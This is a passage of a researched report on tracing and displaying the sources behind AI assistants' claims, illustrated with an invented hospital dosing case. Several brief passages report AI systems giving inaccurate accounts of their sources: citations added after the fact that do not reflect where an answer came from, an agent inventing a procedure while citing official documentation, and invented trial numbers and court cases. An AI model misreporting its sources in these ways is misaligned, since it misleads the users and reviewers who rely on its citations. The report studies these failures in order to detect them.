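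Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of 100% for BLIP, compared with 65% to 79% when they asked the model GPT-4o to list the sentences behind an answer. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models may do better. More importantly, a passage counts as accurate here if it reproduces the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. BLIP accepts only passages that meet this test, so the 100% follows from its design. Given the hospital's database, BLIP would return the line containing 28.

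A model can also reproduce the right answer from a passage that doesn't support it. Asked when a paper appeared, it may give the same year from a reference list entry for a different paper. A version of BLIP that looks for up to five separate passages takes about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much computation as the original question, and the reader must still judge which passages support the answer. Calculations are harder to trace. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 depends on all five numbers, but a model that sees only the 3 will also answer 3.

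Eight people then checked answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents with BLIP's passages, with passages found by ordinary similarity search, and with no passage. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the similarity search passages 3.1. They judged the amount of information to be right 82% of the time with BLIP and about 21% with similarity search. Without a passage, they often searched by keyword and skimmed about 18 matches on average.

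These ratings come from a very small group and don't show whether anyone caught a wrong answer. The retrieved passages were also a weak comparison, because the researchers limited them to 5% of the text, a size that had reproduced the model's answer at most 46% of the time in the earlier tests. GPT-4o's own lists of sentences reproduced it more often, but the participants never saw any.

A sensible minimum is to log every passage the software gives to the model, which adds almost no overhead. BLIP is worth its extra overhead when those passages are too long for a busy user to read. Neither method establishes that a passage supports the claim, which the next section covers.

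### Figures computed from data

The provenance of a computed figure is the data, the query that selected from the data, and each step of the calculation, since there is no passage to quote. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attach all of this to a number in a chatbot's answer.

In one example, a product manager asks a chatbot where an online shop loses its international mobile customers. The chatbot replies that 31.3% of South African users leave between filling a cart and checking out. She can't tell whether that is a percentage of all South African mobile visitors or only of those who put something in a cart. The chatbot offers her the code behind the number, but she doesn't program.

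In Law and colleagues' technique, the model calls software tools to build a reference table. Each row defines a group of visits, each column runs a calculation on that group, and filters narrow the groups further. Each cell stores the results and the steps that produced them, and every result has its own identifier. When the model writes a number in its answer, it wraps the number in a tag containing the identifiers of the results it used and any arithmetic between them. In this example, the tag for "31.3%" subtracts the 36% of visits that reached checkout from the 67.3% in which someone filled a cart. The manager can hover over the number to see all the steps behind it.

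She can answer her question from the chain, which shows that both percentages are shares of all South African mobile visits. As a share of visits with something in the cart, the loss is 31.3 ÷ 67.3, or about 47%, and she might well respond differently to that number.

The steps in the table are trustworthy because the tools log what they actually ran. The link to them is less so, because the model still chooses which identifiers go into the tag and could choose the wrong cell. (A later section covers how users responded to these citations.)

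The hospital's 28 is itself calculated. Laboratories usually estimate kidney filtration from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using a formula that includes the patient's age and sex. Different formulas can give different results for the same sample, so the record should name the one used. In PROV, such a procedure is a plan, and a record can link it to the activity and the agent that followed it.

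### Statements from the model's training

A language model can also produce a statement from what it learned in training, without using a supplied document. Such a statement usually has no traceable source. Methods that trace an answer to training data need access to that data. Lin and colleagues point out that this data is unavailable for closed models such as OpenAI's, and that developers of openly released models such as Llama 3 often withhold it too.

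The invented assistant's third claim, that patients in a trial had fewer bleeds at the lower dose, may be of this kind. The record would show that the assistant used the trial report, but the report does not contain the finding. Software that cites every document it gave the model would still cite the report for this claim, mistaking use for derivation as in the example of the unused paint.

BLIP's definition suggests a partial test. If the model gives the same answer after the software removes every sentence of the source, it didn't need the source. This doesn't prove that the answer came from training, because the guideline's threshold may have been available to the model from both its training and the passage. But the document's presence is then weak evidence of where the answer came from.

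The system should mark statements the model wrote without a recorded source with a label like "written by the model, no source recorded", the model's version, and the date. Leaving the source field empty would be ambiguous because PROV allows incomplete records, so a blank could also mean that a program lost the source.

### Where the chain breaks

Summaries lose provenance easily. Suppose a ward note reads "filtration 28 on 3 March". A discharge summary reports this as "poor kidney function", and a model that summarises the discharge summary writes "chronic kidney disease". Each step looks reasonable given the one before it, but the date was lost at the first step, and a single reading cannot show that a disease has lasted for months, as a chronic disease must. The final summary should therefore link to the ward note and the laboratory result as well as to the discharge summary.

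The same loss occurs between AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. If one agent searches, a second summarises and a third writes the recommendation, each may pass on its text without the identifiers. A `wasInformedBy` line would record only that something passed between them, which isn't enough to trace a claim. The sending agent should pass on the identifiers with the text, and the receiving agent should flag any item that arrives without them. The record should also show which agent acted on behalf of which, because under PROV an agent that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

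Copying a result can make it look newer and better confirmed than it is. A doctor who pastes the 28 into a note on 10 March gives it a new date, and a later search finds two documents that agree, although the laboratory tested only one sample. PROV can record the number in the note as a quotation from the laboratory result, which would let software recognise the two as a single measurement.

Web pages can change while their addresses stay the same, so W3C treats a page and each of its versions as separate entities. Suppose that a month after the assistant quoted the guideline, the publisher lowers the threshold for halving the dose from 30 to 25. Anyone who follows a link to the page will think the assistant misquoted the guideline. A link to the version the assistant used will show that the quote was accurate, provided the publisher keeps old versions online.

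### Keeping a copy or keeping a link

Publishers often don't keep old versions of their documents, so the system may need its own copy of what it used. Text takes little storage. At 2,000 recommendations a month, each resting on three passages of 2,000 characters, the passages take up about 12 megabytes a month. Storing a complete 5-megabyte document for every passage would take 30 gigabytes a month, but many of the passages would come from the same few guidelines, and the system needs only one copy of each version.

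The more serious problem with copying is privacy. A copied blood result is a second medical record that needs its own access controls, and it may survive after the hospital corrects or deletes the original. A link leaves the data where the hospital already protects it. If the link goes through the hospital's normal login, people without permission to open the patient's file can't use it to see the data.

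It therefore makes sense to copy public material, such as guidelines, trial reports and web pages, where the licence allows it. Where it doesn't, the system can store a link and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, recalculating the hash gives a different code, so a reviewer can detect the change but can't recover the old text from the hash.

For patient records, the better default is to store a link to the exact version, together with the value shown and its date. The value and date are enough to reconstruct what the doctor saw about the kidney reading, but they are still medical data and need the same protection as the patient's file. If the hospital's database overwrites old results, they may also be the only remaining evidence that the screen showed 28.

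## Linking each claim to a source and checking that the source supports it

A log of retrieved documents can't show that the trial report fails to support the assistant's third claim, about fewer bleeds. To catch that error, the system has to attach a passage to the claim, and then a person or a program has to compare the two.

### Three ways to attach a citation

The model can cite sources as it writes. Software searches for relevant passages, gives each one an identifier, and instructs the model to put the right identifier after every factual claim. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on AI search, includes example instructions that require the model to use only identifiers the search returned, and to say what is missing instead of guessing when the sources fall short. The software then turns the identifiers into links.

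This takes little computation because it needs only a single pass. A short program can reject any identifier that is not on the list, but it can't check whether the model put the right identifier after the right sentence. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to cite, the approach also depends on how precisely a model handles the format of its instructions.

Alternatively, the model can write its answer without citations, and a program can then search for a passage to match each claim. *SAFE* (2025) describes a version that also edits the answer where necessary. Citing afterwards works with any model, and even with text written by a person, but the second stage adds to the running cost. It also tends to find passages that resemble the claim, whether or not they support it. A report about the right drug at the right two doses looks like an excellent match for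 the claim about bleeding, whatever the trial found. And a search for "fewer bleeds at the lower dose" is more likely to find the one small trial that agrees than three larger ones that don't.

The remaining approach, described in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024), is to select exact quotations from the sources and then write each sentence from them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, associate this kind of planning with more fine-grained citations, so a doctor can check a sentence instead of a forty-page guideline. A program can also confirm, without any judgement, that the quotation appears word for word in the source. The selection is the weak point, because if the system leaves out the sentence that qualifies a quotation, everything written from that quotation will be too strong. The model can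 also overstate a well-chosen quotation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, used four sets of questions to compare adding citations while writing an answer and adding them afterwards. They found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations covered and how many of the citations were correct. Search quality mattered most under both approaches, so a designer with a limited budget should probably improve the search first.

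For the hospital, quoting first suits guidelines and trial reports, where the exact wording matters. Ordinary software can copy the kidney reading and its date from the laboratory record and attach the link, so none of these methods are needed for it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers describe how well an answer's citations work:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ claims that need support

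citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims that need support and has 12 citations. Six claims are fully supported and have 9 citations in total, all of them good. Two other claims have 3 citations in total, none of which support them, and the last two claims have no citations. Recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and precision is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

A system can score well on precision or recall while doing badly on the other. If it makes ten claims and cites a supporting source only for the safest one, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. If it attaches every document to every claim, recall is as high as the documents allow, but most of the citations are useless and the reader has to find the good ones.

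Both measures treat all claims alike. Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which the question had already supplied, but not for "three months", the length of the coma. A designer should therefore list the claims that a recommendation depends on and require support for each of them, regardless of the average scores.

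In the hospital's case, two of the three claims match their sources, so recall and precision are both 0.67. The kidney reading counts as a success because the database does contain 28. These measures don't cover whether the source itself is sound, which a later section discusses.

### Checking support automatically

People can't check every citation in a busy system, so researchers use programs that test whether the cited passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, "In this trial, 4% of patients bled on the half dose and 7% on the full dose" entails "a smaller share of the trial's patients bled on the half dose", but not "the half dose is safer", because the half dose might have led to more strokes.

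Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used such a program, HallOumi, to audit Google's AI Overviews. These are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. To find out how far they could trust HallOumi, the researchers judged 100 statements by hand. The totals they report give this breakdown:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
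|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |

The program agreed with people on 81 of the 100 statements. It was more likely to reject a supported statement (16 of 67, or 24%) than to accept an unsupported one (3 of 33, or 9%).

Knowing both error rates makes it possible to correct the overall result. Let *q* be the share of statements that the program passes, *s* the share of supported statements it passes, and *f* the share of unsupported statements it passes. The true share of supported statements is then

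*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

HallOumi passed 47.1% of the audit's cited statements, so *p* = (0.471 − 0.091) ÷ (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567. Agnoli and colleagues report the same corrected figure, 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The correction is based on only 100 statements.

The hospital's assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a month, with three claims each. If 10% of those 6,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with HallOumi's error rates would catch about 545 of the 600 and miss 55. It would also reject about 1,290 supported claims, so seven in ten of its warnings would be false, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. It makes more sense for the system to deal with a rejected claim before anyone sees it, by searching again, narrowing the claim or leaving it out. The hospital also needs to measure the checker on its own documents, since these error rates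 come from one program and public health pages.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the checking model each claim along with the text of every source the overview cites, so a claim can pass because of a source attached to a different sentence. This fairly tests whether the overview is faithful to its sources as a group, but it doesn't measure citation precision, and a doctor who clicks the link beside a claim that passed could still land on a page that doesn't support it.

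Checks can also stop too early when one AI agent passes its work to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent wrote a note containing statistics and cited only a report by the OECD, an international economic organisation. The statistics came from other documents, and the OECD report did not support them. A second agent copied the statistics and the citation. Its sentence matched the note, so the error could be found only by checking the sentence against the OECD report.

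### Correct citations and faithful citations

A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also retrieved and had a causal influence on the statement. For example, a model may produce "Berlin is the capital of Germany" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same on the screen as a faithful one. Citations that a separate search adds afterwards are unfaithful by design, because their sources had no part in producing the text.

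The experiment used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was on topic but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

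The paper's abstract describes this as post-rationalisation in "up to 57% of the citations", but the 57% is the share of planted phrases that drew a citation in one version of the test. It is weak evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The result does show that the model often cited a document merely because it contained the right words, but not where the answer came from. The model could have taken the answer from the original document and then matched words carelessly when it cited. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that one model is a narrow basis for a conclusion and that a firmer one would require looking at the model's internal states.

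A correct citation is enough for the doctor deciding on one prescription, because she needs to know what the guideline recommends, not how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters to the hospital when a source changes. If the guideline's threshold drops to 25, an assistant that works from the passage will stop recommending half doses for patients at 28, but one that works from its training may keep recommending them while citing the new guideline. The hospital can test for this before release by changing the threshold in a test copy and asking the same question again. The test follows from Wallat and colleagues' proposed condition that altering the relevant information in a cited document should change either the statement or the evidence behind it.

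Displayed citations can also leave out sources that contributed to the answer, so the log has to record the full search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) refers to work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited, and it warns against treating the citations as a full record of the search.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was. Such a relationship might be expected if the answers came from their citations. Scored against criteria written by physicians, overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness). They suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on its training, that the sources may be out of date, or that the citations may have been added after the answer was written.

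The finding may also reflect omissions, which accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. Even a perfect citation on every sentence would not supply the missing information. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the citations are decorative, and stronger evidence that a well-cited answer can still be poor.

Designers learn even less from counting citations. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. A high citation rate therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, although with only six models compared, a moderate relationship between the two could easily have gone unnoticed.

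### How citations fail

The third claim in the hospital's recommendation can illustrate each common failure. Only the second row describes what happened in the invented case. The other rows are variations on it.

| Failure | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The assistant cites a trial number that no registry contains | Looking up the number |
| Real source that says something else | The trial exists, but its report doesn't mention fewer bleeds | Comparing the claim with the passage |
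| Partial support | The trial found fewer bleeds only in patients over 80, and the claim says "patients" | Comparing each part of the claim |
| Selective quotation | The quoted sentence reports fewer bleeds, and the next one reports more strokes | Reading the text around the quotation |
| Dead link | The publisher has moved the report | Opening every link at regular intervals |

An invented source is the most embarrassing of these failures and the easiest for software to prevent. A real source that does not support the claim is harder to spot, because the link opens and the title looks right. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes an agent that made up a procedure for a cloud computing service, including the commands, and cited the service's official documentation. A reader who checked only that the page existed would have missed the error.

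Selective quotation is the hardest error to catch automatically. The quotation is genuine and entails the claim, so it passes an entailment test. A checker could instead read the surrounding paragraphs and judge whether anything in them would change the recommendation, but that is much harder.

A claim can still be true if its link is dead, but a doctor who gets an error page can't tell whether the report has moved or never existed. This is another reason to keep copies of public documents.

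### Measured rates

In the most recent audit, Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's answers to 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements they could score. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's answer included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

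The 56.7% figure leaves out statements that had no citation, so it is not citation recall. The overviews contained 4,996 uncited factual statements and 12,175 statements that HallOumi could score. If all of these statements needed support, recall was about (0.567 × 12,175) ÷ (12,175 + 4,996), or 40%. This estimate still omits 2,618 statements that had at least one source that could not be opened and no support from the sources that could.

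Overviews were also more likely to cite no source for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). However, the questions were longer than ordinary searches, and the gap was smaller among the shorter questions.

Other audits of AI Overviews have produced better figures. Agnoli and colleagues mention one that used the same checker and found support for 67% of statements. Xu and colleagues used simpler non-medical questions and a different checker, and found 11% of claims unsupported. Anyone comparing two products should therefore use the same questions and checker for both.

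*Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to questions about mental health and found that 7.3% had no citations. The figure was 14.5% for ChatGPT, 7.1% for Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% for Perplexity, an AI search engine. The audit did not test whether the citations supported the answers, so Perplexity's low figure doesn't show that its answers were better supported.

In biomedical research, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. Nearly all the cited sources existed, except those of one model, GLM-5.1, which mostly invented trial registration numbers. Of 4,649 citations to real sources, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judging model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

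Precision in that audit is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too. A supplier could accurately advertise either figure. The stricter figure is safer for the hospital, because a finding of "fewer bleeds in patients over 80" is no basis for treating a patient of 50.

Studies from 2025 found similar problems with older models. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists to assess about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. In *Hallucination Free?*, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. They counted an answer as an error if it was false or if its source did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error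 rates as 17% to 33%.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that in SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation of medical references, up to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. The share of individual statements that lacked support could be much lower, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. For example, if each statement has an 80% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of failing.

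Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) is now mainly of historical interest because the systems it tested are several generations old. It found that the cited sources fully supported 51.5% of statements. The 2026 figure for health questions is similar, but the questions and checking methods were different, so the similarity doesn't show a lack of progress.

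### Invented cases in court filings

Court decisions are the best public record of what happens when nobody checks the sources. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically citations to cases that don't exist. It generally leaves out cases where this was only alleged, and it doesn't cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

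The database contained 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The company Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Between June and October it grew by about five cases a day.

These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The growth probably reflects a combination of wider use, more suspicious judges and more thorough collecting. The database probably also over-represents the errors that are easiest to prove. An opposing lawyer can establish in minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to show that a filing misdescribes it. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to court rules that covers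 both errors by requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. Under the spec, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, especially when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A model that lacks confidence should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. If it is unsure of an inessential detail, it should leave the detail out. By that rule, the hospital's assistant should probably have dropped its sentence about bleeding.

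In one of the document's examples, a model that has looked up the population of Paraguay gives the date of the estimate and names the website and the United Nations data behind it. One phrase it recommends for expressing doubt is "if my sources are correct". The document also states that models should not put a percentage on their uncertainty unless a user or developer asks.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the latest update, on 18 August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

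Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and should base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. They should also be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. A hospital may want something narrower, an accurate report of what the official guideline says, with any disagreement marked as the model's own claim.

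The hospital has to put such requirements into its own instructions, because the passage on uncertainty in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is a guideline. Guidelines are the document's lowest level of authority, and the context of a conversation can implicitly override them. OpenAI also states there that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the hospital needs to check the assistant's citations whatever its supplier has published.

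## Arranging the sources on the screen

A citation helps the doctor only if she looks at the source, and people seldom do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students checked ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. This evidence is thin because the study was small and the students had nothing at stake, but people who check citations as part of their work struggle too. In a survey of 203 peer reviewers, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle and 47.3% named mental effort.

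Screen layout affects how much time and effort it takes to check a claim. A designer has to decide which claims get a citation, whether to show the source passage or only a link, where to put it, how much to reveal at each step, and what to show when a claim has no source.

### Which claims get a citation

Each claim the recommendation depends on, such as the kidney reading or the guideline's threshold, should have a visible source. A remark that the drug is widely prescribed may not need one.

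*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, recommends that clinical summaries identify their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from the system's interpretation, and let readers verify high-risk items. The separation of fact from interpretation applies to the recommendation itself. "Halve the dose" is the assistant's conclusion and appears in no document, so a link to the guideline beside it would wrongly suggest that the guideline's writers had considered this patient.

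The citation should come directly after its claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on text generated with evidence, found this placement in 62% of studies and notes that it lets readers check claim by claim. When a sentence makes two claims but has only one link at the end, the reader has to guess which claim the link supports. Of the peer reviewers, 36.9% complained that they couldn't see why a writer had chosen a particular citation. Short sentences with one claim each avoid much of this confusion.

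### A passage or only a link

A link takes up little room, but the reader has to find the relevant lines. A quoted passage lets her compare the claim with its evidence immediately, as long as the passage covers the whole claim.

Current models are good at copying passages but much worse at choosing enough of them to support a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four medical guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A second model judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim.

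Claude Opus 5 supplied accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partially supported nearly all the others. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A hurried reader can mistake a partially supporting quotation for confirmation because it repeats some of the claim's words.

The missing evidence was often in the same guideline sections. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Designers who want to show passages should therefore add a second search for quotations after the model has written its answer, rather than rely on those it picked while writing.

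### Where the source stands

All nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 put references inside the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header. These counts describe suppliers' choices and are not evidence that any of the placements work.

Readers have to scroll down to see references in a footer. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians summaries of patients' records with the references at the bottom. The physicians valued the references, but one suggestion was to avoid the scrolling by showing each reference when the pointer rests on its citation in the text.

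*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of where sources appear on the screen. He and Liu recruited 372 people online to write a short argumentative essay with help from a web-searching chatbot. The topics were universal health care, social media regulation and the editing of heritable genes. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot, write at least 50 words and cite at least four sources.

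Each participant used one of four layouts. All four contained the same title, website and snippet for each source. They differed in whether these details were visible from the start and whether they appeared near the claim.

| Layout | How source details appeared | Visible from the start | Near the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | In a list that opened at the press of a button | No | No |
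| Hover card | On a card, when the pointer rested on a citation | No | Yes |
| Footer | On cards at the end of each answer | Yes | No |
| Aligned sidebar | On cards beside the text, level with their citations | Yes | Yes |

The layout changed what participants did with the sources. The figures below are averages per participant.

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
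| Times the pointer rested on a source card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times the participant opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading opened sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Layout has by far the largest effect on the measure in the first row. He and Liu's test statistics imply that layout accounts for about 57% of the variation in participants' ranks on that measure, but only about 7% for opening sources. The larger effect is less informative, because a pointer crossing the screen will pass over cards that are always displayed.

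The collapsible list, which hid the sources most, led to the most reading. Without a preview, participants had to click on a citation or open the list to learn anything about a source, whereas a hover card often gave them enough information. That information may not have been enough to cite a source responsibly, yet participants with hover cards cited at least four sources each and opened one on average.

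He and Liu found no significant effect of layout on trust, on how transparent participants found the chatbot, or on their confidence in their essays. The regression coefficients for trust, relative to the collapsible list, were −0.44 for the sidebar, −0.33 for the footer and 0.24 for the hover card. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which to add friction. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none. When there were few citations, participants also rated the sources in the sidebar as less useful than those in the collapsible list.

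### When a sidebar helps

The essays' critical-thinking scores depended on how many citations the chatbot had shown. For the skill of combining several sources, the regression gives this difference between the sidebar and the collapsible list, where *c* is the number of citations:

sidebar − list = −1.53 + 0.07*c*

The sidebar was worse than the other layout with few citations and better with many, and the two were level at about 22 citations. If *c* counts the citations in a whole session, 22 is close to the average, since participants saw about 26 citations over roughly five answers. For the overall score, the equation is −0.36 + 0.02*c*, and the two layouts were level at about 18. Both crossovers are approximate because the coefficients are rounded.

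He and Liu suggest that the sidebar worked as an external memory. It kept the sources in view, so a participant comparing many of them did not have to remember them while she read. With only a few sources, there was little to remember, but the sidebar still drew her attention away from the text. Participants' recorded actions fit this account. After a period of writing, those with the sidebar turned to the sources 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those with the collapsible list.

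Hover cards suited checks made during the task. After inserting a citation, participants with hover cards went straight back to writing 39% of the time, while those with a sidebar or footer more often looked at other sources next. A card also shows one source by itself, which may make it easier to judge. With hover cards, scores for evaluating the strength of evidence rose with the number of citations, by 0.08 per citation relative to the collapsible list. Reported workload rose too, probably because participants had to open the cards one at a time and remember their contents.

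These results are a weak basis for a whole design. He and Liu assigned the layouts at random but not the number of citations, which depended partly on what participants asked and how often. Participants who received many citations may therefore have differed in other ways from those who received few. The regressions also compare each layout only with the collapsible list, not with the other layouts. For combining sources, only the sidebar's slope was statistically significant, but it was 0.07 and the hover card's was 0.06, which is weak evidence that the sidebar is better than the hover card.

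The outcome is also quite different from a decision about a patient. A language model, GPT-5.1, scored the essays, which averaged about 125 words. Unlike doctors, participants had to cite sources to finish. The scores measured how well writers used evidence, so a writer could score well without noticing a false claim.

### How much opens at each step

A layout can also show a little at first and more on request. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that first shows its sources as a collapsed list. The list expands to show titles and publication dates, and links to external documents open in a reading window inside the record system. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees two designs for reaching an excerpt directly, by clicking on a citation or on highlighted text in the answer. In a third design, a button marked "Researched"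 under the answer opened an overview of the sources.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, removed the citation marks. When a clinician clicks on any sentence in a patient summary, the original note opens beside it at the matching line, which the software highlights. The 46 clinicians who tried it gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They liked reading without interruption and checking only the statements that mattered to them.

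Those ratings measure convenience, and Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether clinicians caught errors. One of the researchers works for the company Abstractive Health. The software matches each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note and labels the match "verified" if their similarity is at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. A wrong number could still be labelled "verified", because "Kidney function is 28" and "kidney function is 82" are very similar sentences. A doctor would see the mismatch by clicking, but might miss it by relying on the label.

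The most elaborate version of opening by steps is the attribution gradient, which Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built for answers based on scientific papers. It works as follows:

1. The reader clicks on an icon beside a sentence, and the sentence splits into its separate claims.
2. She clicks on a claim and sees excerpts from the cited papers, sorted into those that support it and those that contradict it. The display also separates papers with their own evidence from papers that merely cite someone else's.
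3. She clicks on an excerpt, and the paper opens at the highlighted passage with a short explanation of its relevance.
4. If the excerpt relies on another paper, she can often open excerpts from that paper too.

Showing the excerpts that contradict a claim guards against selective quotation. Opening the papers that an excerpt cites helps when the excerpt comes from a paper that only repeats the claim.

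Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the design on 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person revised one AI-written paragraph with the gradients and another with two existing tools, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and a program that summarises papers in a table. The researchers asked them to correct each paragraph and add detail, as if preparing to share it with a colleague. An outside expert then graded the revisions from 1 to 5 without knowing which tools had been used for each one.

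The average grade was 3.65 with the gradients and 2.35 with the other tools. Participants added 4.4 facts with the gradients and 3.25 without them. Five participants added something false, all while using the other tools. Participants also opened more papers with the gradients, about 4.5 compared with 1.3, and the median visit to a paper lasted 103 seconds instead of 57.

This extra reading didn't make the task feel harder. Participants gave both conditions a median of 4 out of 5 for ease and said they would be more likely to use the gradients again.

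The higher grades came much more from additions than from corrections. Corrections made up 7% of the changes. All of them came from people using the gradients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers hadn't planted errors in the paragraphs, so the experiment is poor evidence about catching mistakes, which a later section covers. It also can't show which step helped. The gradients put everything in one window, while the other tools were separate from the answer, and this difference alone may explain part of the result.

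The software also sorted the evidence unreliably. In a strict audit of the excerpts for one sentence, only 6 of the 33 it had labelled as direct support were direct support, though most of the others were on topic. A more lenient judge agreed with 73.5% of the supporting labels in the test materials. The participants worked around these errors, but 90% of them had taken a course in the subject. The researchers also prepared all the excerpts in advance, so the study doesn't show that the system would be fast enough for a doctor with a patient waiting.

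### When a claim has no source

A blank space is as ambiguous on the screen as in the stored record, because a reader may assume that a claim without a link is too obvious to need one. *VeriFact* (2025), a program that checks clinical text against the patient's record, labels each claim as supported, not supported, or not addressed by the record. Showing the last two separately is useful because a doctor who sees "not supported" should suspect a mistake, while "not addressed" may mean only that nobody wrote the fact down.

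The assistant can leave out an unsupported claim only if the recommendation does not depend on it. If it does, the assistant should withhold the recommendation and list what is missing. For any unsourced claim that remains, the screen should show the "no source recorded" label where the source passage would have been, in the same size type.

### The hospital's screen in two versions

With numbered links, the hospital's recommendation would look like this:

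> **Halve the dose.**
>
> The patient's kidney function is 28. *Link 1*
>
> Doctors halve the dose when kidney function is below 30. *Link 2*
>
> Patients in a trial had fewer bleeds at the lower dose. *Link 3*

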